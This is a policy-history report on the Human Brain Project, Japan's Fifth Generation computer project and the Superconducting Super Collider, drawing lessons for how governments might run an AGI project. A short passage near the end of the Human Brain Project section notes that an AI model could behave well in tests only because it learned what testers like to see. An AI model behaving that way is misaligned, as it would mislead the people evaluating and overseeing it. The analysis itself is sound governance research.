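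An immediate difficulty in simulating the brain is deciding how much detail to include. Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* points out that neurons signal using charged atoms and that genes and proteins affect how they behave, so a simulation might need to go below the level of neurons. The right level depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Weather forecasters can ignore individual molecules because physics shows that pressure and temperature capture what matters, but neuroscientists have no comparable theory for deciding which details of the brain they can leave out.

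The best evidence that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to model a brain comes from the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists finished mapping the connections among its 302 neurons in 1986, but almost thirty years later Christof Koch, who led research at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, said that nobody had a complete model of the worm. Markram was proposing to model the human brain, which has nearly 300 million times as many neurons, without a wiring diagram.

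Eve Marder of Brandeis University, who advised the American brain research programme, objected to the idea of a replica. She thinks a good model is simpler than the thing it represents, so that it reveals general principles. A full simulation would contain many invented details and end up "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

It was also unclear how anyone would know that the simulation had worked. When the 2015 model produced waves of activity like those in living brains, the Blue Brain team found this encouraging. Frégnac replies that much cruder models produce similar waves, so the waves don't show that the details are right. Real neurons can also produce the same output through different combinations of excitation and inhibition, so even a simulation whose signals matched a brain's could be working differently. Frégnac could not find a test for the Human Brain Project as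 unmistakable as bringing the astronauts home was for the moon landings.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, raised a different objection in 2012, before the award. He said the planners had "no clue how to get a large system like that to learn", according to Silicon Continent, a European policy newsletter repeating a remark from the Canadian press. A brain gains most of its abilities by changing its connections in response to experience. A copy of typical wiring with no learning rule might produce realistic electrical activity without being able to recognise a face or understand a sentence.

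Hinton's objection matters most for the project's promises about intelligent machines, and it looks stronger now than it did then. The AI systems that have since succeeded use very simplified neurons and learn from enormous amounts of data. But an official in 2012 would have found it hard to know how much weight to give Hinton, because he was working on a rival approach. Most people who understood Markram's plan well enough to criticise it had a theory, a laboratory or a funding application of their own.

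Supporters pointed out that biologists had also attacked the Human Genome Project, which then succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mainly technological obstacles. Its scientists knew what a gene sequence was and needed faster ways to read it. Nautilus turns this into the general rule that a field is ready for "big engineering" once it has a well-established theory. By this rule, particle accelerators and moon rockets were suitable for huge projects, and simulating the human brain was not. An official could have applied the rule in 2012 without knowing much neuroscience, by asking whether the plan depended on discoveries that nobody had made yet.

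### The open letter

The crisis began in spring 2014, when the project's three-person executive committee, led by Markram, decided to cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception. The 18 principal investigators in that part of the project resigned.

On 7 July the project's critics published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). The signatories wrote that the project was too narrow, badly governed and "not on course". They asked the Commission to examine its science and management carefully before renewing it, and otherwise to spend the money on grants to individual researchers. They promised not to apply for partnering projects, a boycott that threatened about half the budget. More than 800 scientists eventually signed, and the early signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser,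 who won a Nobel Prize that autumn.

Some critics thought that simulating the brain was impossible or pointless, while others were angry that the project's leaders were abandoning brain science for computing. Zachary Mainen, who helped write the letter, made both complaints when he called the project an information technology effort that, "contrary to how it was sold", had no realistic plan for understanding the brain (quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*).

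Frégnac and Laurent focused on who controlled the project. The Commission had given nearly all control of a huge public project to one university and three scientists, two of whom worked there, although much smaller grants normally come with strict oversight. Frégnac and Laurent saw three options: remove neuroscience from the project and rename it, split it in two, or restore the experimental work and reform the management.

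At first the Commission stood by its choice. Two weeks after the letter, Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reported that officials were confident an evaluation already in progress would address the concerns, though they would look at the management structure.

### The mediation report

That autumn the project's board of directors set up a mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. Its 27 members came from inside and outside the project, and in March 2015 all but two endorsed a 53-page report that supported the critics on almost every point.

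The mediators found serious conflicts of interest. Markram and two colleagues controlled the board, which distributed money among 112 institutions and funded its own members' projects. Markram also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. Peter Dayan, a London neuroscientist on the committee, said he could not remember a project of this size that was so badly run.

PsyPost's *After years of conflict huge project could help scientists decipher the brain* reports that the mediators called the project "visionary" but "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole brain. They wanted cognitive neuroscience back in the project, partly because the project needed it to check its simulations against what brains do. They concluded that unrealistic expectations about understanding the brain and curing its diseases had caused a "loss of scientific credibility". They mainly recommended a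 short list of achievable goals, open competitions for outside researchers and honest communication about what the project could deliver.

Dayan had signed the open letter, so not everyone on the committee was neutral. But the Commission's own reviewers, in a separate report days earlier, reached similar conclusions about the management and told the project to avoid unrealistic expectations "at all costs". Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* (2015) quotes the reviewers' call for "important corrective actions". That September, the Human Brain Project (2015) showed its funders slides that called the Commission's review positive and said the project had met many of its expected goals.

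### From a simulated brain to research tools

The board voted to dissolve the executive committee on 26 February, before the mediators had published their findings, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). A larger governing board took over the committee's powers, and Markram lost his place in the executive leadership. The new managers restored cognitive neuroscience, created independent oversight bodies and required every group, including Markram's, to reapply for money every two years.

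The project's main goal also changed to building tools that any neuroscientist could use, though simulation continued. In 2016 it launched six platforms for work such as brain simulation, high-performance computing and robotics. The platforms were largely unconnected at first, and the project's managers kept changing until 2020. In its last three years the project joined the platforms into EBRAINS, a website that gives researchers data, brain maps, software and time on supercomputers.

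The best-known product is the Human Brain Atlas, a set of three-dimensional maps of more than 200 brain areas. Scientists at Jülich built it from thin slices of several donated brains, so it can show how much an area varies from person to person. They also found six previously unknown areas at the front of the brain.

The clearest medical result is a personalised model for epilepsy. Some patients need an operation to remove the tissue where seizures begin, but surgeons often struggle to locate it. The researchers combine a patient's scans with a mathematical model of the brain and simulate the seizures to find their source. A trial in 11 French hospitals recruited 356 people to test whether this improves surgery. Pipa and colleagues did not yet have the results when they finished their assessment in July 2024.

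The project also developed two kinds of computer hardware modelled on neurons and a detailed map of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. That map contains about 5 million neurons, or one for every 17,000 in a human brain, so the project was still far from Markram's original goal.

### Was it worth the money?

Pipa and colleagues judged the whole decade very favourably. They credited the project with over 3,000 publications and 12 new companies, and with bringing together fields that had rarely cooperated. EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users from nearly 1,500 institutions. The project beat nine of the 15 performance targets it had set itself.

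Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016, said the project aimed to change how neuroscientists work in the age of computing and had succeeded (quoted in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*). John Ngai, who runs the American BRAIN Initiative, defends collecting data without a hypothesis when the route to a larger goal is uncertain, and he considers EBRAINS a valuable tool. Both have a stake in large brain projects, but they have a point, because shared tools are a normal and useful product of big science.

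Many neuroscientists remain unconvinced by the project. Fred Wolf of Göttingen, who left after signing the open letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project and saw none. Frégnac, who stayed a member, told Nature that he could see "bits of the brain" but not the brain. Silicon Continent describes the project as widely regarded as a failure.

A comparison with the Graphene Flagship supports the sceptics. Its director reported about 150 publications and more than 13 patent applications for every €10 million. According to Pipa and colleagues' figures, the Human Brain Project produced about 50 to 75 publications and two patent applications for the same money, depending on whether one counts the partners' contributions. Materials science papers may be cheaper to produce, and publication counts don't reflect most of the value of a database. But the flagships were supposed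 to help European industry, and only eight of the brain project's 155 partners were small or medium-sized companies.

The favourable assessment doesn't settle the harder question of whether the same money would have achieved more as ordinary grants. Frégnac complains that nobody has shown why neuroscience needed a flagship instead of several smaller projects. Alexandre Pouget of Geneva, who helped write the open letter, wants an independent audit.

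EBRAINS still depends on public money. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep it going, then reopened the competition and awarded that sum for 2024 to 2026. Pipa and colleagues warn that EBRAINS needs to become easier to use and more attractive to paying customers.

### Why the criticism came too late

Critics had raised the main objections before the award. Hinton made his in 2012, and according to the open letter, many laboratories had refused to join the original proposal because its approach was too narrow. But the Commission chose the winners in private, so sceptics had no chance to argue against a finalist. They got a hearing only after the project had begun, and only because they could threaten a boycott.

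Funders can consult critics earlier, as the United States did. When President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, American neuroscientists also feared that it would take money from other research and chase unattainable goals. The National Institutes of Health put the plan on hold and asked 15 leading brain scientists to redesign it. Over about a year, with public workshops, they dropped any single grand vision and chose to develop better instruments for observing and stimulating neurons, with many teams competing for grants.

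A drawback of the American approach is that scientists tend to design programmes that fund people like themselves. Scientific American also acknowledges that peer review favours established ideas. A panel like the American one would probably have rejected Markram's simulation, but it might also have rejected an unpopular idea that was right.

The Commission kept one safeguard by paying out the money in phases. The first was worth only €54 million, according to the news report *Troubled billion euro brain project secures another 3 years funding*. That is about 13% of what the EU eventually spent, so the critics' letter arrived in time to affect most of the budget. Without the approaching renewal, the critics would have had much less leverage.

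Stopping was still politically difficult. Frégnac writes that once funders have invested this much in a megaproject, it is "doomed to succeed", whatever happens to the original goal, and that some of the Commission officials overseeing the project agreed. The project's new purpose was sensible, but it also let everyone avoid announcing a failure. The Commission kept the project and its name but dropped the original promise, which is a mild form of commitment lock-in.

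The Commission also changed how it chose later flagships. For quantum technology and batteries, it picked the subjects itself and invited proposals within them, so no single scientist could win a billion euros with one vision. The promise behind RAISE, its pilot for AI in science, is even smaller.

### Whose judgement would an AGI project rely on?

The newsletter Silicon Continent is one of the few sources to compare the Human Brain Project with an AI company. In 2015 Demis Hassabis mentioned the project in passing as a competitor of DeepMind. DeepMind became a leader in AI while the brain project was abandoning its main goal. The newsletter concludes that Europe's shortfall in research funding is mostly private, because its governments already spend about the same share of GDP on research as the American government does. The comparison is a little unfair, since it uses only two famous cases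 and ignores all the AI companies that failed. But the investors in those companies lost their own money, and other companies were free to try something else.

The remaining lessons for AGI are inferences. The most important difference is that AI companies already have products. Nobody in 2013 could try out Markram's proposed brain simulation, but a government choosing a company to build AGI could test the candidates' current systems itself and pay outsiders to test them too. Officials wouldn't have to understand how a model works to see that it can write a program. This removes much of the difficulty that defeated the Commission.

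Products are weaker evidence about the future, so a company could still exaggerate how soon it will reach AGI or how much a training run ten times larger would help. The contract in MacAskill's design would also be worth far more than €1 billion, because it would come with a monopoly. If Frégnac is right that larger prizes produce larger promises, governments should expect extraordinary promises. Bidders would have a strong incentive to tell each government what it wanted to hear about jobs, security or beating China.

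Claims about safety would be the hardest to check because, as Frégnac points out about brain simulations, the right output can come from the wrong mechanism. A model might behave well in tests because it shares its makers' goals, or because it has learned what testers like to see. A government could watch a model for months without learning which is true. The test proposed in Nautilus therefore gives different results for two parts of AGI work. Making models more capable by enlarging them looks fairly close to engineering, but ensuring that people can control very powerful ones still depends on missing science. That work would suit many competing teams better than one central plan.

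Governments would also have trouble finding judges. Most of the people who know frontier AI best work for the companies that would be bidding, while academics often can't see the methods or afford the computing power. Petropoulos and colleagues would make each programme director defend a plan before a panel of experts. This is much better than a single secret decision, but it works only if the panel is informed and independent. A government could improve its chances by publishing the reviewers' names and inviting rivals to submit objections before it signs anything. Rivals would be biased, but their objections could still be correct, as those of many biased neuroscientists were about Markram.

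Outside reviewers could reliably catch the kind of faults the mediators found in about six months, such as managers who fund themselves, advisers who report to themselves and goals with no test of success. They would be less useful on the central scientific question, because AI researchers disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, whereas neuroscientists largely agreed that nobody could simulate a human brain by 2023. A government could therefore probably find a respectable expert to support almost any AGI plan.

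Brundage's proposal to commit computing power in small steps would keep the advantage Europe gained by paying in phases. Each step would give critics another chance to be heard, provided the members agreed beforehand on what would make them stop.

The critics of the Human Brain Project also had their own laboratories and grants outside it. They could read its plans, and their refusal to cooperate hurt the project. An AGI project with a monopoly would have few such critics, because it would employ nearly all the experts.

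## The Fifth Generation project: does a central plan fix the wrong method?

Japan's Fifth Generation project started from a more respectable idea than the Human Brain Project did, and its engineers built most of the hardware they had planned. But by the time they finished, the computer industry didn't want that hardware. The project is therefore a good test of the worry about technical lock-in.

### The plan

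By the end of the 1970s, Japanese companies were becoming dominant in memory chips, but their computers mostly followed American designs. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that many people, including Japanese people, thought Japan relied too much on imported science. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a project that would produce original ideas.

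MITI's planning committee first met in 1979 and held well over a hundred meetings before the end of 1981. It considered five kinds of technology, including better workstations and supercomputers for scientific calculation, and decided to build the project around machines that reason. MITI announced the plan at an international conference in October 1981. It kept supercomputing and robotics in separate national projects, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*.

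The name came from a way of grouping computers into generations by their parts. The first four generations used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with very large numbers of components. Nearly all these computers had a single processor that carried out one instruction after another. The fifth generation would have about a thousand processors working together and make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. A typical workstation of the time made about 100,000.

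ICOT, the project's research institute, opened in April 1982. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from a government laboratory. The leading companies lent him his first forty or so engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, for three years each. The project was unusually open. ICOT held conferences and published a journal in English, and it welcomed foreign visitors.

The work had three stages. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leaders, gave the figures in a March 1993 summary that Kahaner excerpted:

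| Stage | Fiscal years | Goal | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989–92 | Complete prototype | About ¥25 billion |

MITI paid for all of it. The final stage was supposed to last three years, but managers added a fourth for testing and improvements.

### Programs made of facts and rules

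A conventional program is a list of instructions. A logic program is a set of facts and rules, and the computer works out which of them it needs to answer a question. The best-known logic programming language is Prolog, which grew out of work in the 1970s by Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in Britain. Here is a complete Prolog program:

```
parent(taro, jiro).
parent(taro, hanako).
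parent(hanako, ken).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines are facts: Taro is a parent of Jiro and of Hanako, and Hanako is a parent of Ken. The last line is a rule, in which the symbol `:-` means "if". X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Taro's grandchildren, the computer does the following:

1. It matches the question to the rule and looks for a child of Taro.
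2. It finds Jiro and looks for a child of Jiro.
3. It finds none, so it goes back and tries Hanako.
4. It finds that Hanako is a parent of Ken, and answers "Ken".

Each successful match is roughly one logical inference. The programmer told the computer only what is true, not how to search. The search is also easy to divide, since one processor could check Jiro while another checked Hanako. ICOT's planners therefore hoped logic programming would connect the reasoning software and the many-processor hardware they wanted. Kowalski wrote in a 1993 retrospective that he had been "delighted" by their choice (Hewitt, 2009, *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems*).

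The connection was harder to make than the planners had hoped. Prolog has no good way to describe several activities that run at the same time and exchange results. ICOT's researchers studied newer logic languages from abroad, and Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, designed a simpler one. ICOT built its main language, KL1, around his design.

KL1 uses "committed choice". When several rules might apply, the computer picks the first one whose conditions hold and drops the others for good. Processors never have to undo one another's work, so they can run in parallel much more easily. But the computer no longer searches through the alternatives by itself. In the family example, a program that committed to Jiro would never find Ken unless the programmer had written out how to check every child. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, calls this a "language shift".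 ICOT had given up much of what made logic programming attractive in order to keep the parallel machines.

The plan was less rigid than critics of central planning might expect. ICOT changed its main programming language partway through, and Furukawa considered Ueda's language the project's most important achievement. But ICOT's leaders never reopened the two larger choices, logic programming and special-purpose hardware.

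### What the machines achieved

ICOT's engineers built five models of a parallel inference machine. The largest had 512 processors, about half the number originally planned, and another had 256. ICOT reported that a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. That efficiency of about 86% is impressive because processors usually lose a lot of time waiting for one another. Researchers also wrote programs for legal reasoning, chip design, genetics and understanding Japanese.

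Furukawa's figures imply that each processor made about 200,000 inferences per second. Sharing the work perfectly, 512 processors would have reached about 100 million, the bottom of the range planners set in 1981. He expected a large machine to reach 1 billion, the top of the range, in about 2000.

McCarthy had predicted something like this in 1983. He considered parallel machines for logic programming a "straightforward engineering task" that would almost certainly succeed, but he doubted the project would achieve its larger goal of shifting computing towards the intelligent use of knowledge. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that nobody was. He thought the problem needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule, and that engineers on three-year loans from computer companies were unlikely to make them.

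By the definition of an overpromise used here, the project's promise to build a fast parallel machine was reasonable, but its promise of computers that would handle knowledge intelligently by the early 1990s was an overpromise, because the evidence against it was available in the project's second year.

### Why few people wanted them

One problem was how quickly ordinary computers improved. The number of components on a chip quadrupled about every three years. Companies such as Intel and Sun could spread the cost of each new design over a huge number of customers, while ICOT was building a few machines for research. General-purpose workstations overtook ICOT's specialized machines and the American machines built to run Lisp, the language most AI researchers used.

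ICOT's software depended on ICOT's own machines, which made the problem worse. ICOT gave its programs away from 1992, but its version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers was good enough only for learning the language and too slow for large programs. The two-year follow-on project was supposed to produce a version that ran ten times faster. ICOT was only then starting to offer its work on the kind of computer that most researchers already owned.

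Faster reasoning also turned out to be less useful than the planners had hoped. Suppose a question takes ten steps to answer, with ten possibilities to check at each step. A blind search covers 10¹⁰ combinations. Each extra step multiplies the work by ten, so a machine that is a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. To do better, the computer needs knowledge about which possibilities to ignore, and someone has to supply it.

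Supplying the knowledge was the hardest part. Commercial AI in the 1980s was mostly expert systems, programs in which engineers had written a specialist's knowledge as rules. MITI's partner agency reported that many Japanese companies were trying expert systems, but that they were unlikely to spread much further because nobody had established good methods for building them. People also know a great deal that specialists never think to mention. The four-line program above can find Taro's grandchild, but it cannot infer that Taro is older than Ken.

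Modern AI avoids this problem by learning from examples instead of relying on people to write rules. Markram's brain simulation also lacked this kind of learning. It would be unfair to blame ICOT for missing this in 1982, because computers were much too slow for today's methods and there was too little digital text to learn from. The planners were right that AI would need a great many processors working in parallel, since companies now train neural networks on that kind of hardware, but they wrongly expected the processors to apply rules written by people.

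In June 1992 the New York Times described the project's end in a story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The story argued that Japan's ability to stay with a long-term plan, usually a strength, had become a liability because the industry had moved in another direction. It suggested that the same might be happening with high-definition television, where Japanese engineers had spent two decades on an analogue system and digital television was now arriving.

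### The alarm abroad

In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, published *The Fifth Generation*. They predicted that knowledge engineering, the building of expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and warned that America was in deep trouble unless it organised an effort comparable to Japan's. Feigenbaum knew the Japanese project well. He also led one of the main groups that built expert systems, so he had a lot to gain if Washington believed him.

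Governments and companies responded quickly. American firms formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The US Department of Defense started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and was meant to produce machine intelligence within ten years. Its goals included a tank that could find its own way. The European Commission set up ESPRIT, a joint research programme in information technology, and Britain started the Alvey Programme. *Project START* describes the consortium, ESPRIT and Alvey as responses to "Japan's challenge".

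ESPRIT's budget was about $5.6 billion. ESPRIT and Strategic Computing had a combined budget roughly sixteen times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project, which had caused the alarm. The comparison is rough, because ESPRIT covered far more than AI, and Europe might have spent some of the money anyway.

In his history of the episode, Colin Garvey (2019) points out that the Japanese project had no plans for commercial products, yet many American computer experts presented it as a threat to their country's economic dominance, and governments across the developed world believed them. This fits McCarthy's account at the time. He complained of "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive, and said that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their own governments.

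The timing supports them. The big foreign programmes were under way by 1984, when ICOT was still in its first stage and had little to show, so foreign governments were reacting to what the project promised rather than to its results. Fuchi told the American magazine Creative Computing (1984) that there had been no spin-offs and that he wasn't looking for any, because companies could pursue short-term benefits by themselves.

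The alarm over the project did some good in Europe. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992), Philip Treleaven wrote that European companies and universities had little contact with each other before the Japanese announcement, even within one country. Afterwards, he wrote, joint research became normal, and his own university, University College London, was working more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Treleaven was an invited evaluator, and Uchida and Fuchi acknowledge in *Preface* that ICOT had asked foreign researchers who had already collaborated with it to do the evaluation. But praise for what happened in Europe did ICOT little direct good, so his account seems believable.

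Garvey's *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020) draws lessons from this race for the present one between the United States and China. One lesson seems to be that openness may not calm a rival. Japan invited foreigners to take part and published its results, and the other countries raced anyway. Inspections like those Katzke and Futerman want could show a government what its rival is building, but the alarm in the 1980s was about who would lead the next industry, which inspections can't settle.

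Another lesson is that governments should ask for evidence from people who won't receive the money. The stakes would be higher this time. Overreacting to Japan wasted some money at worst, but Katzke and Futerman fear that an AGI race could end in war or in a system nobody controls.

### Did it fail?

The project's leaders judged it by the prototype. ICOT wrote that the project had achieved its initial goal and come to a "successful conclusion". MITI's partner agency wrote only that it had met its objectives "to a certain extent". Fuchi sounded resigned in the New York Times, saying that people had criticised the project as reckless ten years earlier and now criticised it for missing its grand goals.

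Others judge the project by its effect on the computer industry. Carl Hewitt's *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) concludes that MITI's strategy "backfired" because Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. Hewitt had long promoted a rival approach to parallel computing, but nobody seriously disputes that the companies refused.

Garvey questions whether this is the right test for a project that never planned to sell anything. He describes it as the first large national AI programme free of both military influence and the profit motive, and argues that people remember it as a failure because it came during a shift from government-funded research to research run by companies for profit. That may explain part of its reputation. But a trade ministry funded the project, and according to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, it did so to boost Japan's computer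 industry. The scientists running ICOT may have thought of the project as basic research, while the officials funding it hoped it would help industry.

Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström, two Swedish computer scientists who took part in the 1992 evaluation, argue in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that ICOT had to compromise because it couldn't produce both the best science and the most useful technology with a fixed deadline and temporary staff. They still admired its leaders for taking on such difficult problems.

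Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya's *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (1997) is probably the most balanced assessment of the project. They treat the project as an experiment in how to organise basic research. Combining different companies' skills may have mattered less than in earlier Japanese consortia, such as the one that developed advanced chips. But Japanese engineers seldom changed employers, so lending them to a temporary institute was a good way to bring them together. The project's greatest benefit was the spread of knowledge, but they doubt that it is a model for others.

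Wider evidence supports their emphasis on basic research. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* compares companies' patents before, during and after they took part in many Japanese government consortia. The consortia worked best when they concentrated on basic research, and slightly worse when the members competed to sell the same products. An AGI project made up of competing companies would have both disadvantages, since it would be building a product that all of them want to sell.

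The evidence suggests that the project was fairly good basic research but failed to redirect an industry. It trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers and advanced the theory of parallel languages. Two of its machines are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

### What an AGI project would commit to

No cited author sets out what the Fifth Generation implies for the design of an AGI project, so what follows is inference.

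A government starting such a project today would almost certainly choose large neural networks, trained first on huge amounts of text and then by rewarding good answers. This is much less risky than logic programming was in 1982, because the method already works and people pay for it. The government would be adopting the industry's method, whereas MITI was trying to replace the industry's method of its day.

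AI hardware also ties a project less closely to one method. ICOT built machines for one style of programming, and they were of little use for anything else. A data centre full of AI chips can train many kinds of neural network, so engineers could change the model's design without replacing the hardware. They would have more trouble with a method that needed different chips, or so little computing power that the data centres had been a mistake.

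Commitments in staffing and law would be more worrying. A project that hires thousands of specialists in one method will have few people who want to abandon that method. A treaty can also contain assumptions about method. MacAskill's limit on training runs, for example, assumes that dangerous systems need a lot of computing. If someone found a way to build AGI with much less, the project might lose its monopoly and the rules would miss the system most in need of inspection. Member governments could adjust the limit, but they would have to agree on how while the technology was changing.

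An AGI project could also be locked into a method that is effective but unsafe. If neural networks kept getting more capable while remaining hard to understand, its managers would have to choose between continuing with them and spending years on a method that was easier to control. ICOT never faced that choice. A monopoly would make the slower option easier because the project would not be racing competitors, and this is the best argument for centralising the choice of method.

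### Several methods at once

The obvious remedy for technical lock-in is to fund several approaches in parallel, as the Manhattan Project did. Its managers paid for several ways of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium, and when the simplest bomb design proved unworkable for plutonium in 1944, a team was already working on another. This redundancy was at least as important as the urgency and budget that advocates tend to mention when they cite the project as a model for AGI.

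Planners still have to think of the right approaches. None of the five technologies that MITI's committee discussed was a machine that learns from examples, so Japan could have funded all five and still missed the method that eventually succeeded. Neural networks were unfashionable at the time, but a few researchers kept working on them with modest grants.

McCarthy's preferred system deals with this better. He wanted funders to accept unsolicited proposals, with researchers choosing their own goals and competing for money, because he thought new ideas mattered more in AI than systematic work on old ones. He rejected an American AI project modelled on the Apollo programme for the same reason. Apollo's managers had a precise plan from the beginning and cut everything outside it, which he thought would be disastrous in AI, where nobody could predict which research would matter.

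His argument is weaker for AGI today than it was in 1983, because much recent progress has come from scaling up known methods, which independent researchers can't do with small grants. At the price that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading training run in 2028, testing three rival methods at full scale would cost about $20 billion, while testing ten at one-hundredth of that scale would cost about $660 million. A project could reasonably start with many cheap trials and then give more money to the few that did well.

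But small trials can mislead. Neural networks looked unimpressive for decades, until researchers had enough data and computing power to make them large. A project that dropped every method with poor early results would have dropped neural networks. No funder can avoid such mistakes completely, but separate funders at least make different ones.

Closing the losing teams also takes discipline. Each would have staff, buildings and perhaps the backing of a member government, especially in an international project where countries wanted work at home. The design by Petropoulos and colleagues partly provides this remedy, because its programme directors would pursue separate plans with deadlines. But a single institution, answerable to one board, would pay all of them, so it could easily end up with several versions of the board's favourite idea.

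### The companies outside the plan

Japan was protected against a bad choice mainly because MITI had not put everything into the project. At its peak, the project cost about ¥7 billion a year, about a third of one percent of the roughly ¥2,150 billion that Japan's electronics and communications companies spent on research in 1990. The companies lent ICOT some young engineers, got them back with new skills, and kept building the computers their customers wanted.

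Cusumano found that the leading Japanese producers were exploring nearly every software technology, by themselves or together. They had also ignored MITI's plans before. In 1966 the ministry created the Japan Software Company, a joint venture of Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC and a bank, to develop a common language for their incompatible computers. Hitachi and Fujitsu then decided to make their machines compatible with IBM's, which largely removed the need for a common language, and MITI closed the venture in 1972. The venture wasted ¥2 billion in subsidies, but the two companies were free to choose a better route.

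The companies' refusal to build ICOT's machines was a failure for MITI, but it limited what Japan could lose. If MITI had been able to make them adopt logic programming, the country might have lost a large part of its computer industry as well as the ¥54 billion.

Among the designs for an AGI project, only MacAskill's would remove much of this protection from the start. Its ban applies only to large training runs, so outsiders could still test new ideas on a small scale. But testing a method that shows its value only at large scale would require approval from the project, where the people deciding would be running the method it might replace.

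## The Superconducting Super Collider: will political support last?

Japan's trade ministry funded the Fifth Generation project to the end, although few companies wanted the result. American politicians were less patient with the Superconducting Super Collider. The House of Representatives approved its construction by a large majority in 1989. Four years later, after the government had spent about $2 billion, the House voted to cancel it, again by a large majority.

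### Why the machine was so big

Physicists make new particles by smashing known ones together, which turns some of the collision's energy into mass. A proton is a bundle of smaller particles that share its energy, so only about a tenth of the energy in a proton collision can go into making anything new. In the early 1980s nobody knew how heavy the Higgs boson was, and physicists thought they might need up to 2 trillion electron volts (TeV) of usable energy to find it, or whatever did its job. Colliding protons at 40 TeV would provide more than enough. That was more than 20 times the energy of the most powerful American machine, the Tevatron at Fermilab near Chicago, and would require a 54-mile ring with about 10,000 superconducting magnets.

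In *A bridge too far*, Riordan (2016) argues that the collider's size was also a political choice. In 1983 a government advisory panel recommended a machine of 20 to 40 TeV instead of a much smaller one at Fermilab that would have cost about $600 million. The following year European physicists decided to plan a proton collider for a tunnel that CERN was already building. A 20 TeV American machine would then have looked too much like the European one, and the Reagan administration wanted to restore American leadership.

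Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987. The Department of Energy invited every state to offer a site and chose from 43 bids, according to *Tunnel Visions*, a book review in Physics Today. In November 1988, within days of George Bush's election as President, it picked Waxahachie, a Texas town of 18,000 people near Dallas. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had rated the site outstanding on every major criterion, and Texas had promised $1 billion. But some observers were suspicious because Bush was a Texan.

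### Where the extra billions came from

The department's first estimate was $4.4 billion at 1988 prices, or $5.3 billion with expected inflation. By 1989 the estimate was $5.9 billion. Engineers then widened the opening for the beams in the magnets, one of several changes meant to ensure that the machine reached its planned collision rate. Wolfgang Panofsky, who had founded Stanford's accelerator laboratory, proposed saving hundreds of millions of dollars by reducing the energy to 35 TeV. A panel of physicists unanimously kept it at 40 TeV, and in January 1991 the estimate rose to $8.25 billion.

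Rezendes (1993) explained the rest of the increase to Congress that June in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*. Part of it was $1.2 billion in costs that the department had left out of its estimate. The new Clinton administration had also proposed finishing three years later to reduce annual spending, which would add at least $1.6 billion to the total. On these figures, about half of the increase since 1987 came from redesign and corrected estimates, a fifth from the omitted costs and more than a quarter from the proposed delay.

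Rezendes, of the audit office GAO, also described how too little funding can prevent a project from being finished even if nobody cancels it. The laboratory calculated that with $650 million a year from the federal government, the collider would be finished 18 months late and cost $570 million more. With $550 million a year it would never be finished, because overheads and inflation would eventually use up most of the money. Clinton's budget planned $551 million for 1995 and only slightly more for the next two years, with a big increase promised for 1998.

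Congress had been warned about the cost. The last four accelerators the department built had cost 46% more than planned on average, and Webre calculated in 1988 that the same overrun would bring the Super Collider to $6.4 billion at 1988 prices. That is roughly $7.7 billion with the department's own allowance for inflation, much closer to the truth than $5.3 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1991) also reported that one internal department estimate had put the eventual cost at $11.8 billion in autumn 1990, a few months before officials told Congress it would be $8.25 billion. Different groups in the department had produced different estimates, so officials may honestly have preferred a lower one. But they then repeatedly assured Congress that the project would stay within $8.25 billion, which looks like an overpromise.

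### Physicists, engineers and auditors

The department hired Universities Research Association, a nonprofit formed by 79 universities, to build and run the laboratory. The association could attract good physicists, but it had never managed anything this large and had to invent its procedures as it went along.

The association's contract required a system for tracking cost and schedule. Suppose a contractor plans to dig 10,000 feet of tunnel in a month for $10 million, but digs 7,000 feet and spends $8 million. It has done work budgeted at $7 million, so it is $3 million behind schedule and $1 million over budget. The association gave this system a low priority until May 1992, more than three years after signing the contract, and the results were still unreliable in June 1993.

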